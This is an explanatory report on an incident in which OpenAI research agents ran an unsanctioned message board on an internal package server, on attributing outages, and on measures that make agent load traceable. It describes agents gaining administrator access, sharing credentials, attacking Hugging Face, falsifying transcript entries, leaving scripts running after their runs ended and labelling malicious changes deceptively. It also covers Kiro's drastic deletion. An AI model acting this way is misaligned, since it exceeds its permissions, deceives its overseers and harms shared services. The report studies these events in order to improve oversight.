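Even someone who knows what an agent is doing may find it hard to say whether it is misuse. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool and believes the improvised boards grew out of that training, so exchanging messages doesn't by itself show that agents are breaking a rule. OpenAI also notes that finding shortcuts can be desirable. An agent that looks for a file another agent has already fetched might be saving the repository a download or copying an answer.

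Still, most messages on the later board were easy to recognise once someone looked at them. They shared a two-letter prefix, and many consisted of English words joined by underscores. The investigators used simple text patterns to sort about 93% of the 1.2 million entries by type. An operator who searched for the prefix would have found most of the board but missed messages the agents sent in other parts of Artifactory and on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board's area held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through Artifactory in that period.

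### Traffic that rises together

An operator who can't read the requests may not be able to identify the cause of an overload from totals. If messages were overloading the server, load should be highest when agents post most. But if agents also install the most packages at those times, totals can't separate the effect of the messages from that of the installs.

Suppose each agent makes 10 package requests and sends 5 messages a minute. With $n$ agents, the package requests $P$, messages $M$ and total $T$ are

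$$P = 10n, \qquad M = 5n, \qquad T = P + M = 15n$$

| Agents | Package requests per minute | Messages per minute | Total per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 4,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |

The total is always 15 times the number of agents. It would be the same if each agent made 14 package requests and sent one message, or made 15 requests and sent no messages. An operator who knows only the totals and the number of agents can't tell these cases apart. A year of data wouldn't help, because every new total would still be 15 times the number of agents.

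Knowing both counts still doesn't show which activity uses more of the server's processor time. Suppose a package request takes $a$ milliseconds of processor time and a message takes $b$. Each agent then uses $10a + 5b$ milliseconds a minute, and the measurements give only that sum. If the sum is 60, package requests might take 1 millisecond and messages 10, and stopping the messages would free 83% of the processor time in use. But package requests might equally take 5 milliseconds and messages 2, and stopping the messages would free only 17%. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. When two possible causes rise and fall in proportion, the data can't show how much each one contributes.

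The operator can estimate the split by reading a random sample of requests, if the log records enough of each one to identify it. In the example, about 100 of 300 sampled requests would be messages, which would put the true share between roughly 28% and 39% with 95% confidence. The sample wouldn't show how much work a message takes.

A pause in one activity can make it possible to measure the load from each. If the messages stop while 1,000 agents keep installing packages at the same rate, total requests fall from 15,000 a minute to 10,000, and the drop in processor time shows how much the messages were using.

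On a real service, the ratio of messages to package requests varies, and an analyst may learn something from the variation. But whatever changes the ratio may also change the load in other ways. Agents with impossible tasks had more reason both to post on the board and to probe the repository for a way around the task, so the busiest hours on the board were probably also busy hours for other unpermitted requests.

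OpenAI's logs may include a period when agents used the rebuilt server without a message board. The earliest runs that the investigators studied began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and the first known message on a new board came about 19 hours later, at 16:01 the next day. OpenAI could compare traffic in those hours with traffic over the next few days, adjusting for the number of agents, to estimate roughly how much traffic the board added.

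At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents on the board stopped running at once, and the investigators don't know why. Traffic presumably fell sharply, but the drop can't show how much of the load came from messages and how much from package requests, because the agents stopped sending both. OpenAI hasn't published request counts from before or after the stop. Even if it did, the counts would be for the rebuilt server, which may have behaved differently from the one that failed on July 4.

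### Missing and altered records

When investigators can't answer the question from totals, they need records of what individual agents did. The rebuild made such records harder to obtain for the July 4 outage. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI attests that switching to a new copy of Artifactory erased all the messages on the old board. OpenAI also states that it preserved the old server's storage. These statements can both be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept the old disks. In that case, the agents' messages from before the outage may still exist, but no outside investigator has reported examining them. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, which came from the agent believed to be the first to gain administrator access.

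The transcripts from July 7 onwards had approximate start and end times but not the times of individual actions, which are needed to match an agent's actions to a spike in load. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing it had available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance because it had asked its computer for the date, and spaced the other actions evenly between those moments.

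To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times, one at a time, and estimated each from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The method is probably less accurate than it was in this test, because the known times tend to cluster, which makes the hidden ones easier to estimate. An error of a few seconds would hardly matter when comparing an agent's work with an outage, but a nine-hour error could make it seem that the work came after the outage when it came before, or the reverse.

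Some transcripts also ended too early. In one case, an agent had started a script that posted to the board whenever a certain program ran, and one of the script's messages appeared about three and a half hours after the transcript's last entry. The agent may still have been working, with the end of its transcript missing. Or it may have finished and left the script running, in which case the script was still sending traffic to the repository after the agent no longer existed.

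About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small test. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough control of the underlying machines to edit or delete messages. Agents had tried to delete messages earlier that month, but none of the attempts the investigators saw succeeded. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the board much, but can't rule it out.

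### Waves of container resets

Some gaps in the transcripts came from containers that reset during a run. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed the latest part of its transcript, but anything it had posted on the board stayed there. One agent later found messages under its own name that it had no record of sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board.

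The resets came in waves, one late on July 9 and two larger ones around the night of July 10 to 11. The agents looked for the cause, partly because they hoped a reset might help them cheat. They first suspected that containers were running out of memory, but dropped the idea when many agents reported resets with little memory in use. After the two large waves, one agent decided that resets came at regular intervals, although two waves give only one interval, which isn't enough to establish a pattern. It persuaded others to hurry their plans before the next wave, but none arrived when it had predicted.

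Another agent built a monitor that sent regular signals to the board, so that a gap would show when a reset had happened. When its container reset on July 12, the monitor seems to have revealed a minor detail of how resets worked, but no agent is known to have found out what triggered them.

The published investigation doesn't establish what caused the container resets either. They may have come from a fault in OpenAI's container system or from its normal operation. Wijk and colleagues also found weak circumstantial evidence that agents had caused some of them by tampering with their containers. OpenAI removed details about the resets and their frequency from the published text, so readers can't test these explanations. The investigators don't consider the missing details important for understanding the incident.

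The resets could also have added load. A container returned to an earlier state may have lost packages that its agent had installed since then, and the agent would have to download them again. Many resets at once would then cause a burst of legitimate requests to the repository, which an operator might mistake for misuse. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators report whether this happened.

### Six days with the transcripts

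The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows how much work it takes to reconstruct what a large group of agents did. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and the 1.2 million message entries from OpenAI's copy of the board.

The first transcripts the investigators received left out much of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators chose 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

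For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of ExploitGym runs that mentioned the board's location. The investigators drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. An operator could similarly check an explanation of an overload by drawing requests at random from the repository's log and trying to find the runs that sent them. The share of requests the operator could not trace to a run would show how much of the load remained unexplained.

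Three people could not have read all this. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than thirty years to finish them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of model credits that OpenAI provided free.

These AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

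The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One reported that an agent had submitted malicious changes to a private Hugging Face code repository under a harmless-looking label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. An analyst with this bias would judge poorly which requests OpenAI had permitted, because the agents could usually give a reason for what they did.

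GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, running about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Perrigo (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the difficulty goes beyond this case, because people may need AI to investigate increasingly powerful AI.

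The journalist Albergotti (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*: the investigation was a real test of the idea that people could use AI to counter rogue AI, and the idea "came up short". The analysts' errors give this view some support, but the investigators say they could not have done a similar study in the time without AI. They had six days and relied mainly on a model that was itself under investigation, so the result doesn't show what a longer inquiry using a different model could achieve.

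### Limits and critics of the investigation

OpenAI set the investigation's time period and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, none of which concerned load on shared services. The investigators could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly or run the internal research model that had powered about 95% of the agents involved.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free credits. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but investigators who rely on a company's invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with it, which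 is a real weakness in the arrangement.

Wijk and colleagues also attribute the July 4 outage to a high volume of agent activity, but this doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's explanation. They had almost no evidence from before the rebuild and were most likely repeating what OpenAI had told them.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that fully investigating an incident like this, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI were enough for a narrower inquiry, which METR considers useful for establishing basic facts quickly.

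Other critics focused on OpenAI's own account. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger thezvi complains that the account left most of the important questions unanswered and showed little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. The prompt would help separate permitted from unpermitted traffic, because it would show what OpenAI had told the agents they could do. Wijk and colleagues confirm that the instructions limited agents to the specified flaw, but don't reproduce the full wording.

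### How two inquiries became one

OpenAI and Hugging Face at first investigated what looked like separate incidents. Hugging Face disclosed a security breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, an alert from OpenAI's monitoring tool led the company to the agents in its own research cluster, but at that point nothing connected them with Hugging Face.

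The connection came on July 20. OpenAI's responders had preserved files from an account on an outside storage service where agents had been storing material. They found Hugging Face credentials in those files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own breach. It had also come across the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname or whether it had recognised the name as OpenAI's.

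These matches were much stronger evidence than the timing. Two unrelated breaches can easily happen in the same week, but they are very unlikely to involve the same secret credentials, the same storage account and a server belonging to one of the companies. OpenAI and the investigators still needed the transcripts to establish which agents had done what.

No company other than OpenAI is known to hold records of the overload in the July 4 outage. Agents had been using the old Artifactory to reach outside websites since May 26, so those sites' logs might show a little of its traffic, but they wouldn't show the package requests and messages that stayed inside OpenAI's network.

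## What it means to say that an AI agent caused an outage

An operator may be unable to say what caused an outage even after tracing every request that reached the overloaded server and learning who sent it, why, and whether anyone had permitted it. This is because people use the word "cause" in several senses, and the same traffic figures can support a different answer in each.

Suppose a server fails when it receives more than 1,000 requests a second. People and automated builds send 750, which is ordinary use. Agents send 200 for work the operator permits and another 150 to exchange messages, which the operator does not permit. The total is 1,100, so the server fails.

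### Four answers from the same figures

| Method | Ordinary use | Permitted agent work | Unpermitted messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of load | 68% | 18% | 14% |
| But-for test | A cause | A cause | A cause |
| Shapley value | One third | One third | One third |
| Departure from normal | None of the blame | None of the blame | All of the blame |

An activity's share of load is its requests divided by total requests. This calculation ignores capacity, so the same traffic would give the same percentages on a server twice as large that never failed.

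The but-for test asks whether the outage would have happened without a given factor. Without the messaging, demand would have been 950 requests a second. Without the permitted agent work it would have been 900, and without ordinary use 350. The server could have handled any of these loads, so all three activities are but-for causes. Courts commonly start from this test, but many factors pass it, and it doesn't rank them. The server's capacity is also a but-for cause, since a server built for 1,200 requests a second would have stayed up.

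The but-for test also gives the wrong answer when the load is more than enough to cause the outage. If the same server could handle only 850 requests a second, removing the messaging would leave 950 and removing the permitted agent work would leave 900, both still too many, so neither would be a but-for cause. Only ordinary use would pass the test, even though the server could have handled it alone. In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), the legal scholar Richard Wright defends a revised test, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Ordinary use and messaging together come to 900 requests a second, which would overload the smaller server, though neither would do so alone. Messaging therefore counts as a cause, and so does the permitted work by the same reasoning.

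The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised his value in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among those who took part. To apply it here, imagine adding the activities to an idle server one at a time, in every possible order. An activity's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which it is the one that tips the server into overload. In symbols, let $v(S)$ be 1 if the activities in a set $S$ overload the server together and 0 if they don't. With $N$ the set of all $n$ activities, the value of activity $i$ is

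$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Three activities can arrive in six orders. No two of them together exceed 1,000 requests a second, so the server overloads only when the third arrives. Each activity comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the responsibility. Ordinary use makes five times as many requests as the messaging but gets the same share, because the overload would not have happened without both.

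These thirds depend on the server's capacity. If capacity were 925, ordinary use and permitted agent work would overload the server even without the messaging. Each would then get half and the messaging nothing, though the messaging would still make up 14% of the load. An operator therefore needs to know the exact capacity at the moment of failure, and an agent with administrator rights may have changed that capacity.

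Defining a cause as a departure from normal comes closest to how people ordinarily talk about causes. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré point out that people name a dropped cigarette as the cause of a house fire rather than oxygen, which the fire also needed, because oxygen is always there. Likewise, if the server receives 950 requests a second every day, people would name the messaging as the cause of the outage.

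However, "normal" can mean what usually happens or what the rules allow, and an activity can be normal in one sense but not the other. Suppose agents had been sending 150 messages a second for weeks, and permitted agent work jumped from 80 requests a second to 200 on the day of the outage. The jump would be unusual, but only the messaging would break the rules. At OpenAI, the message board was 53 days old when Artifactory failed, so messages were part of the usual traffic by then.

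People seem to give rules a good deal of weight when they judge what caused a problem. In *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave participants a story about a department that lets administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's supply but tells professors to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor take one pen each, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs one. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had. Engineers who find both permitted and unpermitted agents on a failed server may well judge that the unpermitted ones caused the failure, regardless of how much traffic each agent sent.

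### Three hundred small contributions

Suppose the 150 messages a second come from 300 agents, each sending one every two seconds. Without any one agent, demand would still be 1,099.5 messages a second and the server would still fail, so no single agent is a but-for cause. The 300 agents together are a but-for cause, because demand without them would be 950, which is within capacity. The operator would have to remove 200 of them to bring demand down to capacity.

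The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, includes an example of the same problem. Three people separately lean on a car parked at a mountain overlook, and it goes over the edge. Any two of them would have been enough to push it over, so each can truthfully say that it would have gone over anyway. Under the Restatement's rule, each is still a cause. The messaging agents are in the same position, because any 101 of them, on top of the other traffic, would have been just enough to overload the server, and every agent belongs to many such groups.

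That makes each agent a cause but doesn't show how responsible each one is. *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, defines a factor's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that factor would prevent the failure. Removing one messaging agent would prevent the outage only after the operator had removed 199 others, so its degree is 1/200. Removing ordinary use would prevent the outage with no other change, so its degree is 1. These degrees don't add up to a fixed total, so an operator can't use them to divide up a bill.

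The Shapley value does add up, but it depends on what the operator counts as one contributor:

| How the operator groups the traffic | Share that goes to messaging |
|---|---|
| Three activities | 33% |
| Ordinary use, permitted agent work and 300 separate messaging agents | 11% |
| 1,100 separate requests | 14% |

The figure is 11% because a messaging agent can overload the server only if ordinary use and permitted work both arrive before the 101st messaging agent, which happens in about one in nine orders of arrival. In the last row, all requests are alike and get equal shares, so the Shapley value equals the share of load. An operator could also merge the permitted work and the messaging into "agent activity", the phrase OpenAI uses about July 4, and the agents' combined share would then be half.

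A sensible way to choose is to count decisions. When 300 people overload a server, each has made a separate decision, and stopping them may mean persuading most of them. But one person can launch 300 agents with a single command, all running on the same model with similar instructions. That person's decision is a but-for cause of the outage even though no single agent's conduct is, so examining the operator's decision instead of each agent's conduct largely resolves the puzzle about small contributions.

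Developers still have to decide how each agent should behave when its own effect on a shared system is too small to notice. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself. A developer who accepts this would want an agent to consider what would happen if every copy of it did the same. A polling agent that checks for a file twenty times a second would clearly fail that test.

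### Repair, prevention and blame

Engineers who are restoring a service need to apply the but-for test to the present, by asking what they could stop now to bring the service back and what else that would disrupt. In the example, stopping any one of the three activities would work. Stopping the messages interrupts no permitted work, but it leaves only 50 requests a second of spare capacity. If the overload has lasted ten minutes and 60,000 requests are waiting, the backlog takes 20 minutes to clear. If the engineers also pause the permitted agent work, it takes four minutes. They may reasonably pause work that broke no rule, and doing so implies nothing about fault.

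Prevention requires finding a change that would also avert other outages. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that people single out abnormal factors because those are usually good places to intervene. Blocking the messages would be an obvious step, but the server would still run at 95% of capacity on a normal day, and a rise of about 6% in demand would bring it down without any misuse. An operator who looks only for what was abnormal will miss that the server was already close to its limit on a normal day. Share of load is useful here because it shows which activity's growth to plan for.

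Blame depends on rules and on what people knew and could control. The messaging broke a rule, but the blame could still fall on the people who launched the agents, those who left the channel open or those who saw a warning and let the run continue. Saying "an agent caused the outage" can mislead readers about who is responsible. Hart and Honoré observe that when a person freely and deliberately does harm, lawyers tend to trace the cause back to that person and no further. Treating an agent's choice as that kind of act would shield its operator, whereas treating it as more like a machine's malfunction would extend the inquiry to whoever built, configured or supervised the machine. It isn't settled which view is right for agents, and companies have an obvious interest in which one people adopt.

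### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, failed after an engineer used Kiro, the company's coding agent. The Financial Times reported the case in February 2026, citing four unnamed people. *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* (Landymore) recounts their claims that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the disruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had skipped the normally required approval from a second person. A senior employee called this outage and an earlier one small but "entirely foreseeable".

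In a reply published the next day, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that only one service had failed, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, that the failure affected only one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes a further statement that places the region in mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence".

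Amazon's account and that of the newspaper's sources are mostly compatible. Kiro worked under a role, or set of permissions, that was too broad. Nobody else reviewed the change, and Kiro chose a drastic repair, a deletion that took the service down. Amazon doesn't deny the deletion in its reply. By the but-for test, the role and the choice are both causes, because the deletion would presumably have failed with a narrower role, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a gentler repair. Amazon and the newspaper's sources each named the factor they considered abnormal.

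"Coincidence" is a stronger claim. It implies that a person with the same role might just as easily have deleted the environment. Comparing rates would test this. Suppose Kiro deletes a live environment in 10 of every 10,000 repair jobs, and engineers given the same jobs would do so in 2. Then at least 8 of Kiro's 10 deletions would not have happened with a person in charge, and the tool's involvement would usually matter. If the rates were equal, Amazon would have a good case for calling the tool's involvement a coincidence. The company told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither Amazon nor the newspaper has published rates.

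The accounts conflict, or seem to, on three points:

- Amazon called the event brief, and its reply gives no duration to set against the reported 13 hours.
- Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, while the senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Both could be true if an engineer approved the whole job at the start.
- Amazon called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but Landymore quotes it as telling the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error". The statements are consistent only if the other incident happened without affecting AWS.

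Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A reviewer could stop a bad deletion whether a person or an agent proposed it, so the dispute over whose error it was doesn't matter much for prevention. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) also treats permissions as the main issue, but adds that agents act on them faster than people do and don't stop to consider whether a change feels right.

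It matters more for blame. Landymore objects to blaming the engineer, because employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. An employer that presses its staff to use a tool bears some responsibility for what they do with it. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation in which the tool worked properly. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell what interests they had.

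### Four American outages in November 2026

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA) disrupted email, flights, payments and a classified network. Many people suspected that AI was the cause. Investigators and companies have since explained two of the four failures in some detail.

Microsoft's outage closely resembles the example of the overloaded server. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, attributes it to a hidden defect in the version of Windows on the servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. Three conditions together exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination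 normal and says it would have done no harm without the defect. If the failure needed the defect and all three conditions, the Shapley value assigns each of the four a quarter of the responsibility, while judging causes by their departure from normal assigns all of it to the defect. The defect is also the better thing to fix, since Microsoft can hardly prevent peak demand.

The defect had been present since July, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, also lists a failed containment system as a cause. That failure may explain why so many people lost service, which is a separate question from why the first servers stopped responding.

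The FAA halted nearly all departing flights for about five hours on November 13 after equipment in Arkansas flooded the agency's telecommunications network with messages. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports instability at 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centres. FAA head Bryan Bedford said the equipment made 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or at most 250 a second. That rate is not especially fast, so the network's age evidently mattered.

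Those involved have since named different causes. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames router incompatibility (The Straits Times, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, 2026). The same article gives the position of HPE, which sold the equipment. Bedford told a House subcommittee on December 1 that the preliminary cause was a bad router installation (ABC News, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, 2026). The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress that the department needed to oversee contractors better (Scripps News, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, 2026).

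| Who | Factor named | Remedy sought or implied |
|---|---|---|
| L3Harris | Two incompatible types of router, made worse by a recent move from copper to fibre | A software change by the router's manufacturer |
| HPE | None in its own device, which "worked as it was configured" | A different configuration |
| Bedford | "Bad installation" of a router on a line with a fault | Replacement of the old network |
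| Duffy | Insufficient oversight of contractors | Closer oversight |

All of these factors could be but-for causes of the same flood. Hart and Honoré describe a famine that a farmer blames on drought and an international food agency blames on a government that built up no reserves. They agree on the facts but take different things for granted. In the FAA case, neither the companies nor Duffy named AI as a cause. Each company also took its own work for granted, and Duffy had a stake in which cause was chosen because he was asking Congress for another $50 billion.

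Less is public about the other two failures. Chase blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also cites an FBI official who traced the trouble to software the bank had released earlier that day. Customers of several other banks reported delays on transactions involving Chase. Officials told NBC that the NSA's outage was not a cyberattack but gave no cause, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). Neither Chase nor the NSA appears to have published a technical report since.

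### Three claims about AI and the November outages

Public discussion of the outages mixed three claims that need different evidence: that AI agents acted on the failed systems, that flaws found by AI led to hurried repairs that broke the systems, and that the outages were unrelated.

The claim about agents comes mainly from Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, who told Fox News on November 16 that he believed AI was responsible. Lichtenberg reports that Mullin was relying on a technology industry contact he would not name. The contact theorized that programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm systems too slow to keep up. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, shared the suspicion and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. Lichtenberg notes that the claim is hard to prove, though Marcus thought outside researchers might find evidence in public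 logs.

The evidence that AI agents caused these outages is thin. Microsoft denied that agents were involved, and its account describes a mechanism that doesn't involve them. The explanations of the FAA's failure do too. A company may have reasons to deny AI involvement, but a dated sequence of technical events is stronger evidence than an anonymous theory. Agents are harder to rule out at Chase and the NSA because so little is known about those outages. An AI tool could also have written one of the faulty pieces of software, but that would be a different kind of involvement, since the tool need not have touched the live system.

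The claim about hurried repairs has better sources. According to Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Fortune that badly implemented patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages. The patches were meant to close security flaws that advanced AI models had helped find. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same. Deutscher reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said more broadly that companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before.

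Chase's account fits this claim, because a security patch is one kind of software release. But neither the bank nor the FBI official, as Lichtenberg quotes them, said the release patched a flaw that AI had found. The claim is therefore plausible for the banks and the NSA, based on secondhand reports. Extending it to Microsoft would require evidence that the July defect or the November maintenance came from repairing such a flaw. For the FAA, the published explanations point to an equipment upgrade.

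*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) tells the story of the patches, but its headline could easily be read as support for the claim about agents. If the story is right, the AI models' discoveries may be but-for causes, since without them the banks would have had fewer patches to install that week. However, the models found real flaws, as their users wanted, and people decided how quickly to install the fixes.

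Specialists disagree about whether those people did anything wrong. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that this was a failure of implementation, in which the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance regarded the disruption as an unavoidable phase and compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses. If Shah is right, better testing would prevent many such outages. On Steinhauer's view, some outages are necessary to avoid break-ins, and an engineer who causes one may deserve no blame. Outsiders can't choose between these views without knowing how dangerous the flaws were or how much testing the banks skipped.

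The claim that the outages were unconnected also comes from Mullin, who called them "all individually unrelated" in the interview in which he blamed AI. If he meant that no outage triggered another, he may be right, and the claim about patches could still be true, because a surge of patching could raise the risk at many organisations at once without one failure causing another. If he meant that the outages had no common cause, his claim conflicts with Warner's and Clayton's explanations and with his own theory.

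The timing alone isn't enough to establish the cause, because Mullin gave no figure for how often failures of this size normally happen. If they happened independently at an average of one a week, about 63% of years would contain at least one calendar week with four or more. At an average of one every four weeks, fewer than 1% would.

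## Measures that limit agent load and make it traceable

Operators can make another overload less likely without settling what "cause" means. They only need to ask whether each proposed measure would have limited the load and whether it would have shown who produced the load, though few measures do both.

| Measure | Limits the load? | Shows who produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each run | Not by itself | Yes, if every route into the service requires it |
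| Quotas and fair queueing | Yes, if the operator groups runs by who launched them | No |
| Separate instances for risky work | No, but fewer people suffer | Only which group |
| Protected audit records | No | Yes, if they name the run |
| A way to stop a class of jobs | Yes, once someone uses it | Partly, if the service then recovers |

### An identity for each run

The launcher, the system that starts agents' containers, can give each run its own credential, which expires after a set time, such as an hour, unless the launcher renews it. The service logs the credential with every request. Operators can then immediately spot one looping agent among a thousand, because its 1,000 requests a minute are counted separately instead of only in a shared total.

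Short credential lifetimes also limit the harm from copied credentials, which OpenAI's agents shared on their message board. But expiry doesn't help if agents can make new credentials, as they could once they had Artifactory's signing key. The launcher should therefore get identities from a system that the service's administrators don't control. Even then, one agent can relay another's requests through its own container.

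Engineers already have standards for giving programs short-lived identities, and researchers now mostly study what else agents need. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose three linked tokens that identify a person, describe the agent, and record what the person has authorised the agent to do. In a research cluster, the person would be whoever launched the experiment, so a repository that logged all three tokens could link each request to a run and to someone responsible for it. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, argues for such delegation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). If an agent uses a person's login, nobody can tell from the records which of them acted.

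The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could be applied to agents. The centre is seeking comments on whether an agent's identity should be temporary and tied to a task, and on how organisations can keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The paper imposes no requirements.

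All of this work deals mainly with what an agent is allowed to do, but an agent that is allowed to install packages can still install too many.

### What removing the shared credential achieved

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads when it rebuilt Artifactory. This helped somewhat, because agents had given that credential administrator access in June. But agents didn't need it to use the rebuilt service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent created the new message board's folders on July 8 with unauthenticated requests.

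The change did little to reduce load, since a request takes the server as much work without a login as with one. It may even have made the traffic harder to trace, because the shared name at least separated research workloads from users with their own logins, while a blank name could belong to anyone. According to OpenAI's table of events, the service also issued anonymous access tokens on July 9 that were valid for a year, so they would still work after any run had ended.

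To make load traceable, the operator would carry out the repair in a different order, first issuing an identity to every run, then making every route reject requests without one, and only then withdrawing the shared login. Reading has to require an identity too, because agents that repeatedly read a large board can produce more traffic than those that write to it.

Operators have a practical reason to allow reading without a login. A new container needs packages before it can do much else, so if the login check fails, every run stops. The system that issues identities also becomes a shared service that agents can overload. If 10,000 runs start together and renew their credentials hourly, they average fewer than three renewals a second, but all 10,000 renewals may arrive at once. The launcher can prevent this by varying the expiry times.

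### How fair queueing works

A quota caps how much one identity may use, such as 20 requests a second or 10 GB of storage, even when the service is idle. Fair queueing takes effect only when the service is busy. In the basic method, which John Nagle proposed for computer networks in 1985, the system keeps a separate queue for each user and takes one request from each in turn, skipping empty queues.

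Suppose ten users share a server that can answer 100 requests a second. Nine of them send 5 requests a second each, and the tenth sends 500.

| | Requests sent per second | Answered, first come first served | Answered, fair queueing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user | 500 | 92 | 55 |
| Each light user | 5 | 0.9 | 5 |
| All ten users | 545 | 100 | 100 |

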